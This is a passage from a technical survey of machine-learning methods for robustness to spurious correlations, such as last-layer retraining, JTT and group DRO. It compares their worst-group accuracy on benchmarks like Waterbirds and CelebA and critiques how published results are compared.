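|---|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out examples, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% | 80.4% |
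| Random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 65.0% | 80.5% |
| Mistakes, final network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 72.2% | 62.7% |
| Mistakes, early copy | 92.2% | 80.4% | 73.3% | 65.8% |
| Disagreement, dropout | 92.3% | 85.7% | 68.7% | 69.9% |
| Disagreement, early copy | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% | 79.1% |
| Equal groups (their version of DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% | 81.8% |

The CivilComments column uses four groups, so it can't be compared with DFR's 70.1% or AFR's 68.7%, which use 16.

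Selecting examples on which the final model disagrees with its early copy worked most consistently. Selecting mistakes did badly on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training, so the early copy is less biased than the final model. Disagreement can pick out rare examples whichever model is more biased. But random selection did just as well as disagreement on CivilComments, and came within 4 points of it on CelebA. Some of the gain over refitting on all the held-out examples may therefore come from fine-tuning on a small set rather than from the choice of examples.

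Loss-based resampling combines mistakes with losses. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, hold out about 20% of the data and divide each class into images the network got right and images it got wrong. From each class they take the correct images with the lowest loss, which probably have the usual background, and the same number of wrong images with the highest loss. They fit a new last layer to the four equal sets. (One passage in the paper reverses the two choices, but its abstract and figures agree on this version.)

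They tested the method on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with spurious correlations of different strengths:

| Dataset and method | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 84.4% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 71.3% |
| Waterbirds, loss-based resampling | 79.7% | 83.8% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds, DFR | 91.6% | 87.3% | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| CelebA, ERM | 62.2% | 62.2% | 61.1% | 57.2% |
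| CelebA, loss-based resampling | 83.9% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, DFR | 74.5% | 77.4% | 77.2% | 76.1% |

On Waterbirds, the method did worse than ERM when the correlation was weak, because many mistakes then have nothing to do with the background and don't identify the groups well. When the correlation was strong, choosing images by their loss mattered a great deal. At a 95% correlation, choosing at random among the correctly and incorrectly classified images gave only 67.5%. Despite the paper's title, Ghaznavi and colleagues chose the number of images by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels.

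### A free lunch, or better balance?

LaBonte and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer can help without any group labels. They trained a network on 95% of the data, then retrained its last layer on the other 5%, balancing only the classes in both steps. On three of the four datasets, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over training on all the data. They called this a "free lunch" because rare groups were as scarce in the 5% as in the 95%, and they could not explain the gain.

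Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, attributed most of the benefit of retraining the last layer to better group balance in the held-out set. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the training and held-out sets, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer generally beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. When both sets were equally imbalanced and no class balancing was used, retraining gave no clear improvement on any of the four benchmarks.

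On CelebA and CivilComments, the gains from refitting the last layer mostly recovered what a better baseline would have achieved. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes in their ERM baseline by sampling the rare class more often, which works poorly for full networks on those datasets. AFR's weights also improve the balance of the groups, so the same explanation covers its gains. Hill and colleagues conclude that DFR, which uses equal groups, is probably an upper limit for methods that refit the last layer without group labels.

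Their experiments also help explain why reweighting can work here even though its effect fades in a full network. A last layer trained without a penalty was still some distance from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps, so in practice training stops long before reweighting loses its effect.

### When the features have to change

Refitting the last layer can only recombine features that the network already has. The joined images of digits and cars show one way this can fail. Kirichenko and colleagues found a more realistic case in ImageNet networks, which relied more on texture than shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on stylised images, which have misleading textures, raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. *Is Last Layer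 Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that DFR could improve accuracy on the worst group in medical data, but the model remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

Correct-n-Contrast, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a second stage that does change the features. Its first model is biased, as in JTT. Its second model trains on pairs of examples with a *contrastive loss*, which pulls the features of some pairs together and pushes others apart:

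- It pulls together examples of the same class with different predictions, such as a waterbird on water that the first model got right and a waterbird on land that it called a landbird.
- It pushes apart examples of different classes with the same prediction, such as that waterbird on land and a real landbird on land.

The first pair shows the same type of bird on different backgrounds, and the second shows different types of bird on the same background. The features can satisfy both only by encoding the bird more strongly than the background.

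Correct-n-Contrast reached 88.5% on Waterbirds, 88.8% on CelebA and 68.9% on CivilComments, using group labels only for tuning. According to Qiu and colleagues, it required 550% more compute than ERM on average. DFR reached 88.3% on CelebA with ordinary features, so AFR trailed Correct-n-Contrast by almost 7 points there because it lacked information about the groups, not because the features were inadequate. The case for changing the features is stronger when even a group-balanced refit does badly, as it did with texture and shape. A developer with a small group-labelled set can try this refit with little compute before training a second network.

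### Newer methods and newer networks

Zheng, Ye and Zhang, in *ShortcutProbe* (2025), keep the features fixed but try to identify which of them the last layer should ignore. They look for what two kinds of held-out image have in common, such as waterbirds that the network classifies correctly and landbirds that it calls waterbirds. They learn a small set of directions in the features that is enough, on its own, to make the last layer answer "waterbird" for both. Such directions probably encode the water. They then refit the last layer to minimise

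$$\lambda\,\frac{L_{\text{ori}}}{L_{\text{spu}}}$$

where $L_{\text{ori}}$ is the loss on the full features and $L_{\text{spu}}$ is the loss when the layer gets only the suspect directions. The ratio is low when the layer is right about the whole image but can't get the answer from the suspect directions alone.

Zheng and colleagues chose their settings by the accuracy of the worst class, so they used no group labels. Under this restriction, AFR scored 77.8% on CelebA and 66.6% on MultiNLI, while ShortcutProbe scored 83.4% and 74.3%. AFR's developers got higher scores for it with labelled validation data. It is less clear how much of ShortcutProbe's performance comes from finding the right directions, because even randomly chosen directions gave some improvement on a set of chest X-rays.

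| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | Validation set, for fitting and tuning |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | Validation set, for tuning |
| Disagreement with an early copy | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% | Validation set, for tuning |
| Loss-based resampling (95% versions) | 86.9% | 79.4% | | Validation set, for tuning |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 88.5% | 88.8% | | Validation set, for tuning |
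| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 74.3% | None |

Nearly all of these results come from ResNet-50 and BERT. Zheng and colleagues report that ShortcutProbe also works with a larger ResNet and with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Holstege and colleagues repeated their whitening test on a vision transformer pretrained without labels and on DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT. They got similar results to those for the older networks, although DeBERTa-v3 started with a much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI than BERT. Their results suggest that the last layer of a newer network can still underuse its core features. But they fitted an ordinary linear classifier rather than DFR or AFR, so they didn't test whether a balanced refit would be enough to correct this.

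## How well do the methods do when compared on equal terms?

Nearly all the results so far come from papers that introduce a new method. Each paper uses its own baselines, range of settings and validation data, and these choices can change worst-group accuracy more than the choice of method does. Group labels in the validation set have one of the largest effects.

### JTT without group labels for tuning

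Liu and colleagues tuned JTT by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. To find out how much this helped, they also tuned it by average validation accuracy. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
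| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

Tuning for average accuracy favoured longer training and weaker penalties on large parameters, both of which reduce the effect of reweighting. Without group labels, JTT did about as well as Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary networks, which scored 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. Pezeshki and colleagues quote a smaller drop for JTT on Waterbirds, to 71.2%, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

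JTT can do well with few validation labels. With a tenth of the validation set, it scored 86.9% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, no worse than with all of it. With a twentieth, it scored 76.0% on Waterbirds and 82.2% on CelebA. (The caption in the JTT paper lists CelebA as the dataset with the drop, but the paper's numbers and main text both indicate Waterbirds.) A twentieth of the validation set is about 60 images for Waterbirds, including about seven of waterbirds on land, and 993 images for CelebA, including only about nine of blond men. Since these smallest groups are about the same size, the difference between the datasets may be partly luck.

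The Waterbirds validation set is also more helpful than one a developer would normally have. According to the group counts in *SAGE*, 599 of the 1,199 validation images are bias-conflicting, compared with 240 of the 4,795 training images. A validation set of the same size with the training set's mix would have about 60 bias-conflicting images, of which about 14 would be waterbirds on land.

### The same search for every method

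Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on the four standard datasets: ERM, JTT, group DRO, and reweighting and subsampling, each done by group and by class. Reweighting or subsampling by group needs group labels for the training set, while doing so by class needs only the ordinary labels. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of settings and trained each combination five times. They chose the best combination and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy, so every method used group labels for tuning.

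The last column is the average that remains when average validation accuracy decides the settings.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, tuned without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
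| Class subsampling | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

JTT's average gain over ERM was 0.6 points, compared with 16.2 in the JTT paper. It closed less than a tenth of the gap between ERM and group DRO, compared with three quarters in the paper. JTT was clearly ahead of ERM only on CivilComments, where its error set is nearly the same as the set of toxic comments. Class reweighting did almost exactly as well there, and it doesn't need a first model and takes about half as long per epoch.

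Class reweighting's 2-point lead over JTT is less certain because it comes mostly from CelebA, where JTT's results varied by 7.7 points between runs. Among the four methods that don't use group labels for the training data, the only statistically significant difference was class subsampling's poor result on CivilComments. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that class subsampling can discard most of a rare group. On Waterbirds, for example, it would keep only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

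Group DRO ranks first only because of its result on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Few MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word, so the spurious correlation is weak across the dataset as a whole. Group subsampling cuts all six groups to the size of the smallest, which leaves 9,126 pairs, or 4% of the training data. Idrissi and colleagues think that losing so much data cancels the benefit of removing the correlation, while group DRO can adjust the groups' weights more gently.

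### How ERM got from 47% to 80% on CelebA

Liu and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% for ERM on CelebA, while Idrissi and colleagues measured 79.7%. Both used a pretrained ResNet-50 and tuned it for worst-group accuracy. The most likely explanation is that their hyperparameter searches covered different settings.

Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and penalty on large parameters, which they took from Sagawa and colleagues:

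| Learning rate | Penalty | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Chosen for ERM |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | Chosen for JTT |

Idrissi and colleagues got their best ERM result with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a penalty of 0.1, which is not one of the three pairs. All five of their best settings for ERM on CelebA used the 0.1 penalty, which suggests that the strong penalty caused much of the improvement. If so, most of JTT's apparent 34-point gain on CelebA came from comparing it with an ERM model whose penalty was too weak.

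On Waterbirds, ERM improved from 72.6% to 85.5%. The number of images per training step may have contributed, since Idrissi and colleagues' best setting used four, while Liu and colleagues always used 64. The result is sensitive to the settings, since the fifth-best combination scored only 79.4%.

Fifty draws per method cover a smaller share of JTT's options than of ERM's, because JTT has two more settings to choose. For the image datasets, ERM had 105 possible combinations and JTT had 1,890, so the draws could cover almost half of ERM's but less than 3% of JTT's. The 1,890 included the combination that gave Liu and colleagues 81.1% on CelebA, but a random search of this size would usually miss it.

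A more generous comparison takes each method's higher score from the two papers:

| Dataset | Best ERM | Best JTT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 86.7% | 1.2 points |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 81.1% | 1.4 points |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 4.7 points |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 69.3% | 8.0 points |

JTT then leads by an average of 3.8 points, and its largest lead is still on the dataset where class reweighting also works. On Waterbirds and CelebA, a developer with a group-labelled validation set could get nearly all of JTT's benefit by tuning ERM properly.

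### Choosing settings without group labels

A developer without group labels can't find this strong version of ERM. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, every method lost between 10 and 24 points. JTT lost 19.7 and fell below ERM.

Group labels were more useful for validation than for training. ERM that used group labels only for tuning scored 73.5%, while group DRO that used them only for training scored 65.6%. The validation sets are also much smaller, so labelling them costs less.

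Group subsampling lost the least, 10.4 points, and was also the least sensitive to settings. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak penalty and no early stopping, it lost 1.5 points, while the other methods lost between 6.5 and 12. A method that works over a wide range of settings depends less on a validation set to find the right ones.

When group labels are unavailable, there are better ways to choose a model than by average accuracy. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and health data, found that choosing by accuracy on the worst class was surprisingly effective. This requires only the ordinary labels, though a model can do well on every class and still fail on a group. The benchmark also found that existing methods improved on ERM for some kinds of imbalance between groups but not for others.

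Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification without Any Group Information*, designed uLA, a method that needs no group labels for training or tuning. It extracts information about the bias from a network pretrained without labels, and uses a biased model's predictions in place of the spurious feature. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, report that uLA's worst-group accuracy is 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. This is about the same as JTT with validation labels on Waterbirds, and 5 points higher on CelebA. On a ten-digit Colored MNIST with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, uLA's average accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 63.1% for group DRO and 35.2% for ERM.

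### New methods that use no group labels

Zhao and Zhang's own method, FG-CCDB, also works without group labels. It makes its first model more biased in several rounds:

1. Train a first model on a random 10% of the training set.
2. In each class, select the half of the training examples on which the model is most confident. Most of these should be bias-aligned.
3. Train a new first model on the selected examples, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been three such rounds.
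4. Treat the last model's prediction $s$ for each example as its spurious feature, and group the examples by $s$ and the true label $y$.
5. Train the second model, sampling each example in proportion to

$$w_{s,y} = \frac{P(s)}{P(s\mid y)\; n_{s,y}}$$

where $n_{s,y}$ is the number of examples in the group. The fraction $P(s)/P(s\mid y)$ on its own would make each background equally common among waterbirds and landbirds. Dividing by the size of the group goes much further. With the true groups in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land would make up 70% of the sampled images and landbirds on water another 25%, so the spurious correlation would be reversed. Zhao and Zhang defend such extreme weights on the ground that large groups are more varied than small ones, so equal numbers are not enough.

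When tuned by worst-class accuracy, the method scored 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA. With the true groups in place of the inferred ones, it scored 91.8% and 89.1%, so true group labels for the training set added about a point on Waterbirds and nothing on CelebA. This is a fairer test of group inference than most, because only the source of the groups differs.

FG-CCDB also did well on UrbanCars. When both the background and the nearby object were unusual for the type of car, its accuracy was 4.9 points lower than on images like those in the training set. The drop was 16.4 points for group DRO, 40.1 for JTT and 69.2 for ERM.

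SAGE generates new images instead of reweighting old ones. It clusters CLIP's features and fine-tunes an image generator to produce pictures from a chosen class and cluster. It then doubles the training set with generated images, mostly from rare clusters, and trains an ordinary classifier. Finally, it merges similar clusters and refits the classifier's last layer on a separate generated set in which the resulting clusters are equally common. This set replaces the group-labelled images that DFR needs.

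Most of the improvement comes from the refit. The extra training images alone raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 49.8% on CelebA. Refitting alone raised it to 88.6% and 82.6%, and doing both raised it to 89.5% and 85.7%. The size of the generated set also mattered, since two other sizes gave 84.1% and 85.9% on Waterbirds.

In the same experiment, refitting on real group-balanced images from CelebA gave only 62.8%, far below the result with generated images. This gap reflects a weakened version of DFR more than any advantage of generated images. Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% with real images, but SAGE's version of their method used a single balanced sample and left out the penalty that keeps most weights at zero.

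The third method, CHORD, comes from *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It looks for bias-conflicting examples in the features of several pretrained networks and of the model it is correcting. In each network's features, it marks the examples that are closer to another class's average than to their own. It then rescales the features of the model it is correcting to reduce the difference between marked and unmarked examples, and keeps the marked examples that move back to their own class. Finally, it refits the last layer on equal numbers of these and ordinary examples.

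CHORD scored 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. Without the six other pretrained networks, it scored 84.3% on CelebA. When random splits replaced the networks' splits, the score fell to 75.3%, so the networks contribute useful information. JTT and ERM didn't have these networks, only their own pretrained weights.

CHORD has a further advantage on Waterbirds because it refits on the validation images. It doesn't use their group labels, but half of the images are bias-conflicting, so even LaBonte and colleagues' unbalanced refit did well on them. In CelebA, blond men are as rare in the validation set as in the training set, so CHORD's CelebA result is stronger evidence for the method.

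### Which figures are new, and which are copies?

The table below lists which group labels each result used and where else its figures appear. "Validation" means that the method used the labels only to choose settings, except for DFR, which also uses them to fit its last layer.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Measured by | Same figures in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% | Liu and colleagues | Zhao and Zhang; Li and colleagues |
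| ERM | Validation | 85.5% | 79.7% | Idrissi and colleagues | |
| ERM | None | 73.2% | 44.6% | *SAGE* | |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | Liu and colleagues | *SAGE*; Li and colleagues |
| JTT | Validation | 85.6% | 75.6% | Idrissi and colleagues | |
| JTT | None | 62.5% | 40.6% | Liu and colleagues | *SAGE* (CelebA only) |
| Class reweighting | Validation | 86.1% | 82.9% | Idrissi and colleagues | |
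| uLA | None | 86.1% | 86.5% | Tsirigotis and colleagues | Zhao and Zhang; Li and colleagues |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | *SAGE* | |
| FG-CCDB | None | 90.6% | 89.2% | Zhao and Zhang | |
| CHORD | None | 93.1% | 89.1% | Li and colleagues | |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | Kirichenko and colleagues | All three 2026 papers |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | Sagawa and colleagues | Liu and colleagues; Zhao and Zhang; Li and colleagues |
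| Group DRO | Training and validation | 87.1% | 86.9% | Idrissi and colleagues | |

Later papers have reused the 47.2% that Liu and colleagues reported for ERM on CelebA. Li and colleagues' rule was to report the better of the published result and their own rerun for each method they compared with CHORD, but they kept 47.2% even though Idrissi and colleagues had published 79.7%. Li and colleagues, like Zhao and Zhang, also list the 47.2% as a result without group labels, although Liu and colleagues had used validation group labels to get it.

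For a developer without group labels, though, a baseline in the forties is about right. SAGE's ERM run scored 44.6% with standard settings. The three new methods roughly double that, so they solve a problem that tuning ERM can't solve without group labels. On CelebA, they beat Idrissi and colleagues' ERM, which needed those labels, by 6 to 10 points.

Copied figures cause a different problem on CivilComments, where Zhao and Zhang's table combines results for different sets of groups. They report 78.5% for their method and 70.1% for DFR, and conclude that methods without group labels can beat fully supervised ones by a large margin. But DFR's figure is for the 16 overlapping groups, while the 79.1% they list for LaBonte and colleagues' disagreement method is for four. LaBonte and colleagues' version of DFR scored 81.8% on those four groups. CHORD's 80.5% is also listed beside DFR's 70.1%,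 and the same mismatch could explain much of that gap.

Published tables sometimes disagree even about which labels a method uses. Li and colleagues list uLA as needing validation group labels, but Zhao and Zhang list it as needing none, which matches the original description of uLA. Li and colleagues also list Correct-n-Contrast as needing none, but SAGE's table lists it as needing group labels for validation, which matches that method's original description.

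CHORD's speech experiment avoids most of these problems because it includes new ERM and group DRO runs. The task was to recognise actors' emotions from recordings. Li and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy for five definitions of the groups, based on sex, race and age. CHORD averaged 67.0% and ERM 59.6%, although CHORD used none of these attributes. Group DRO averaged 59.2% with a separate model for each definition, but Li and colleagues trained each model only once, without tuning.

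### When the validation set is small and biased

The standard benchmarks have enough rare examples in their validation sets to make tuning possible. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used far fewer. They applied DFR, group DRO and three methods based on explanations of a model's predictions to the same biased networks, but did not test JTT. Most of their experiments used 800 training images and 200 validation images, with the same spurious correlation in both sets. The rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images, so validation accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

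In a version of the CelebA hair-colour task where 98% of the people in each class were of one gender, the uncorrected network had a worst-group accuracy of 38.2%. DFR lowered it to 35.8% and group DRO raised it to 39.4%, even though both methods had the true group labels. On the full dataset, both methods reach almost 90%.

The test was also harder than usual in other ways. The networks were small and not pretrained. DFR had to refit the last layer on training images, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so it could learn little more from them.

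Tuning had also become unreliable on a task of recognising smiling faces, where the spurious feature was the opacity of a watermark. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with labels from an automatic tool, even though only a fifth of the images that the tool assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to having only two validation images per rare group, which is too few to choose a model reliably.

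Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation did best overall, and it doesn't use group labels. It alters each image until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher then checks whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. On the hair-colour task, this raised worst-group accuracy to 52.1%. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender used a network trained on group-balanced data, which gave the method information about the core feature that DFR and group DRO didn't have.

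## When does the assumption that simple means spurious fail?

Finding groups without group labels depends on the assumption that the feature a network learns first is spurious. This holds for Waterbirds, where the background is easier to learn than the bird. But suppose the task were to recognise the background, and the bird were the spurious feature. The first model would then learn the core feature, and the few images it got wrong would mostly have an unclear background or a wrong label. Giving those images extra weight would make the second model rely less on the background and more on the bird. Nam and colleagues found that spurious features that are harder to learn than the core feature are harmless under ordinary training, so trying to correct for them can help only a little and could do a lot of harm.

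### Two explanations for the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that inputs and labels alone can't settle which feature is spurious. Their example has a label and two features, each with two possible values. In a version of Colored MNIST, the features would be the digit's shape and its colour. They match the label this often:

| | Colour matches the label | Colour doesn't match |
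|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape doesn't match | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Overall, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Now suppose that the data comes in equal parts from two environments, such as two hospitals or two years, and that nobody recorded which example came from which. Two different explanations fit the table exactly:

| Explanation | Feature | Matches in environment 1 | Matches in environment 2 |
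|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is the core feature | Shape | 75% | 75% |
| | Colour | 80% | 90% |
| Colour is the core feature | Shape | 80% | 70% |
| | Colour | 85% | 85% |

A method that uses only the combined data must produce the same model under both explanations, so it will rely on the wrong feature under at least one of them. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because both explanations imply the same proportions.

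Theorem 1 generalises the example, with a core feature defined as a direct cause of the label. Lin and colleagues prove that, for any dataset whose inputs and labels are produced by a core feature and a spurious feature, another pair of features could have produced the same distribution, with part of the original spurious feature counted as core. Any method that works without outside information must therefore rely on an assumption about which features are spurious. For JTT and LfF, the assumption is that the first model relies mainly on the spurious feature.

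The theorem doesn't cover methods that use group labels for validation, because those labels are outside information. If colour were the core feature, a developer who tuned JTT on groups defined by digit shape would see worst-group accuracy fall as the upweighting increased, and could choose a weight close to 1. A developer can't make this check with methods such as XRM, which use no group labels at any stage.

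Lin and colleagues tested the point by swapping the roles of shape and colour. In the usual Colored MNIST, shape is the core feature, and colour matches the label in only 10% of test images. In their version, MCOLOR, colour is the core feature, and shape matches the label in only 10% of test images. The table gives test accuracy:

| Method | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the core feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |
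| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant learning with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL relied on shape both times. This helped greatly on the first dataset but worked badly on the second, where training without any correction would have given 80.1%. LfF seems to have relied mostly on colour both times. It scored 7 points above ERM where colour was spurious and 6 points below it where colour was core. Only the method that was given the environments did well on both datasets.

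Many datasets record when, where or with what equipment each example was collected. Developers can check whether the first model relies on a spurious feature by comparing its accuracy across those sources. In the example, a model that used only colour would score 80% and 90% in the two environments if colour were spurious, but 85% in both if it were core. *ZIN* builds this idea into training by using the recorded information to divide the examples into environments. It chooses the division in which a shared classifier performs worst relative to separate classifiers for each environment. The check fails if the spurious feature is equally misleading in every environment.

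### How different must the environments be?

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, start from the easier case, in which the environments are known. Their statistical results assume that the features follow normal distributions and that the label depends linearly on the core features. Suppose there are $d$ feature dimensions, of which $k$ are core. Let $|\mathcal{E}|$ be the number of environments, and let $\gamma$ measure how much the spurious features' relationship to the label varies between them. The number of examples needed from each environment is then proportional to

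$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

This also requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction, because otherwise a method could not identify some spurious features. Halving the variation quadruples the number of examples a method needs, and if there is no variation, no amount of data is enough. Data from a few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones.

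Even with enough data, the computation can be too hard. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search could solve from a moderate number of examples, but that no efficient algorithm could solve if a certain related search problem is hard. They assume this hardness rather than deriving it from better-known assumptions. On small artificial problems with 20 features, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. They regard Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST as comparatively easy because the spurious signal in each is strong and has few dimensions, so success on them doesn't rule out much harder problems elsewhere.

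To measure variation in practice, Zhou and colleagues calculate each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest value from the highest. In the example from *ZIN* with shape as the core feature, colour has correlations of 0.6 and 0.8, a range of 0.2, while shape has 0.5 in both environments, a range of zero. The median range over all of a network's features roughly indicates how informative the environments are. If it is small, Zhou and colleagues advise collecting data from more varied sources before trying other algorithms.

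Their evidence for this measure is weaker on real images. On Waterbirds, the median range rose from 0.22 to 0.42 between two settings, and the worst-group accuracy of an invariant learning method rose from 74% to 86%. But the second setting also had a weaker spurious correlation, and ERM improved more, from 68% to 84%.

### How simple are spurious features in practice?

Defenders of these methods can accept the impossibility result and still argue that the assumption is usually true. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness* (Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan, 2023) tested the assumption on two benchmarks by training a simple model to recognise the spurious feature and, separately, the core feature. For Waterbirds, this meant classifying backgrounds without birds and birds without backgrounds. Nam and colleagues made no separate measurement of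 this kind in their experiments.

| Dataset | Simple model | Spurious feature | Core feature | Core feature, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Linear | 100% | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Waterbirds | Shallow convolutional network | 78.4% | 60.4% | 96.2% |

In both cases the simple model was much better at recognising the spurious feature. When trained on the actual Waterbirds task, it scored 93.3% on the training images but 54.9% on the test images, where the background doesn't predict the type of bird. A model that used only the background would have scored 50%.

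These results support using a small first model on the two datasets, but researchers built both by adding a spurious feature that was easy to see. The evidence is weaker on CelebA, a natural dataset. Vasudeva and colleagues found no significant difference in complexity between gender and hair colour there, and their method, which makes the final model's predictions depend less on a simple model's, improved worst-group accuracy very little. JTT and SPARE do improve it, but this may be more because blond hair is rare than because gender is easier to learn.

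Vasudeva and colleagues define a spurious feature as any simple feature that correlates reasonably well with the label. They acknowledge that such a feature may be relevant to the task, but argue that every method has to assume something because none can handle all possible changes in the data. That justifies making some assumption, but a developer still has to check whether this one holds. A developer who suspects a particular feature is spurious could label a few hundred examples for it and test whether a small model learns the target as easily as that feature. If it does, the model's mistakes won't identify the bias-conflicting examples well.

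Even when the spurious feature is the simpler one, two-stage methods can go wrong for other reasons.

### When there are several spurious features

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to study what happens when an image contains more than one misleading feature. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on an urban or country background, next to an object such as a fireplug or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training images, independently of one another. The training set has 8,000 images, according to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), which gives these groups:

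| | Object matches the car | Object doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the car | 7,220 | 380 |
| Background doesn't match | 380 | 20 |

Suppose the first model learns only the background. It misclassifies the 400 images in the bottom row, and if each counts 19 times, the background no longer predicts the type of car. But the object still matches the car in 380 of the 400, or 95%, the same as before. The second model can therefore switch from the background to the object, which is now the easiest rule to learn, and still be right on 95% of the weighted data.

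Yang and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff when they ran JTT and EIIL on UrbanCars and stopped training the first model after one or two epochs. The table shows how many points accuracy fell below the average on the training mixture when one or both features didn't match the car.

| Method | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, one epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
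| JTT, two epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, one epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, two epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| SPARE, two epochs | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

Training the first model for an extra epoch made JTT less dependent on the object but much more dependent on the background. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the minority groups it infers. JTT and EIIL miss many minority images and have to give the ones they find a very large weight, which amplifies any weaker correlation among those images. SPARE finds more of the minority images, so it can use smaller weights.

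Worst-group accuracy was 55.8% for JTT, 50.6% for EIIL and 76.9% for SPARE. The table lists a gap of 8.9 points between SPARE's average and worst-group accuracy, but its average accuracy was 96.6%, which is 19.7 points above 76.9%. SPARE is well ahead of the other two whichever figure is correct, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

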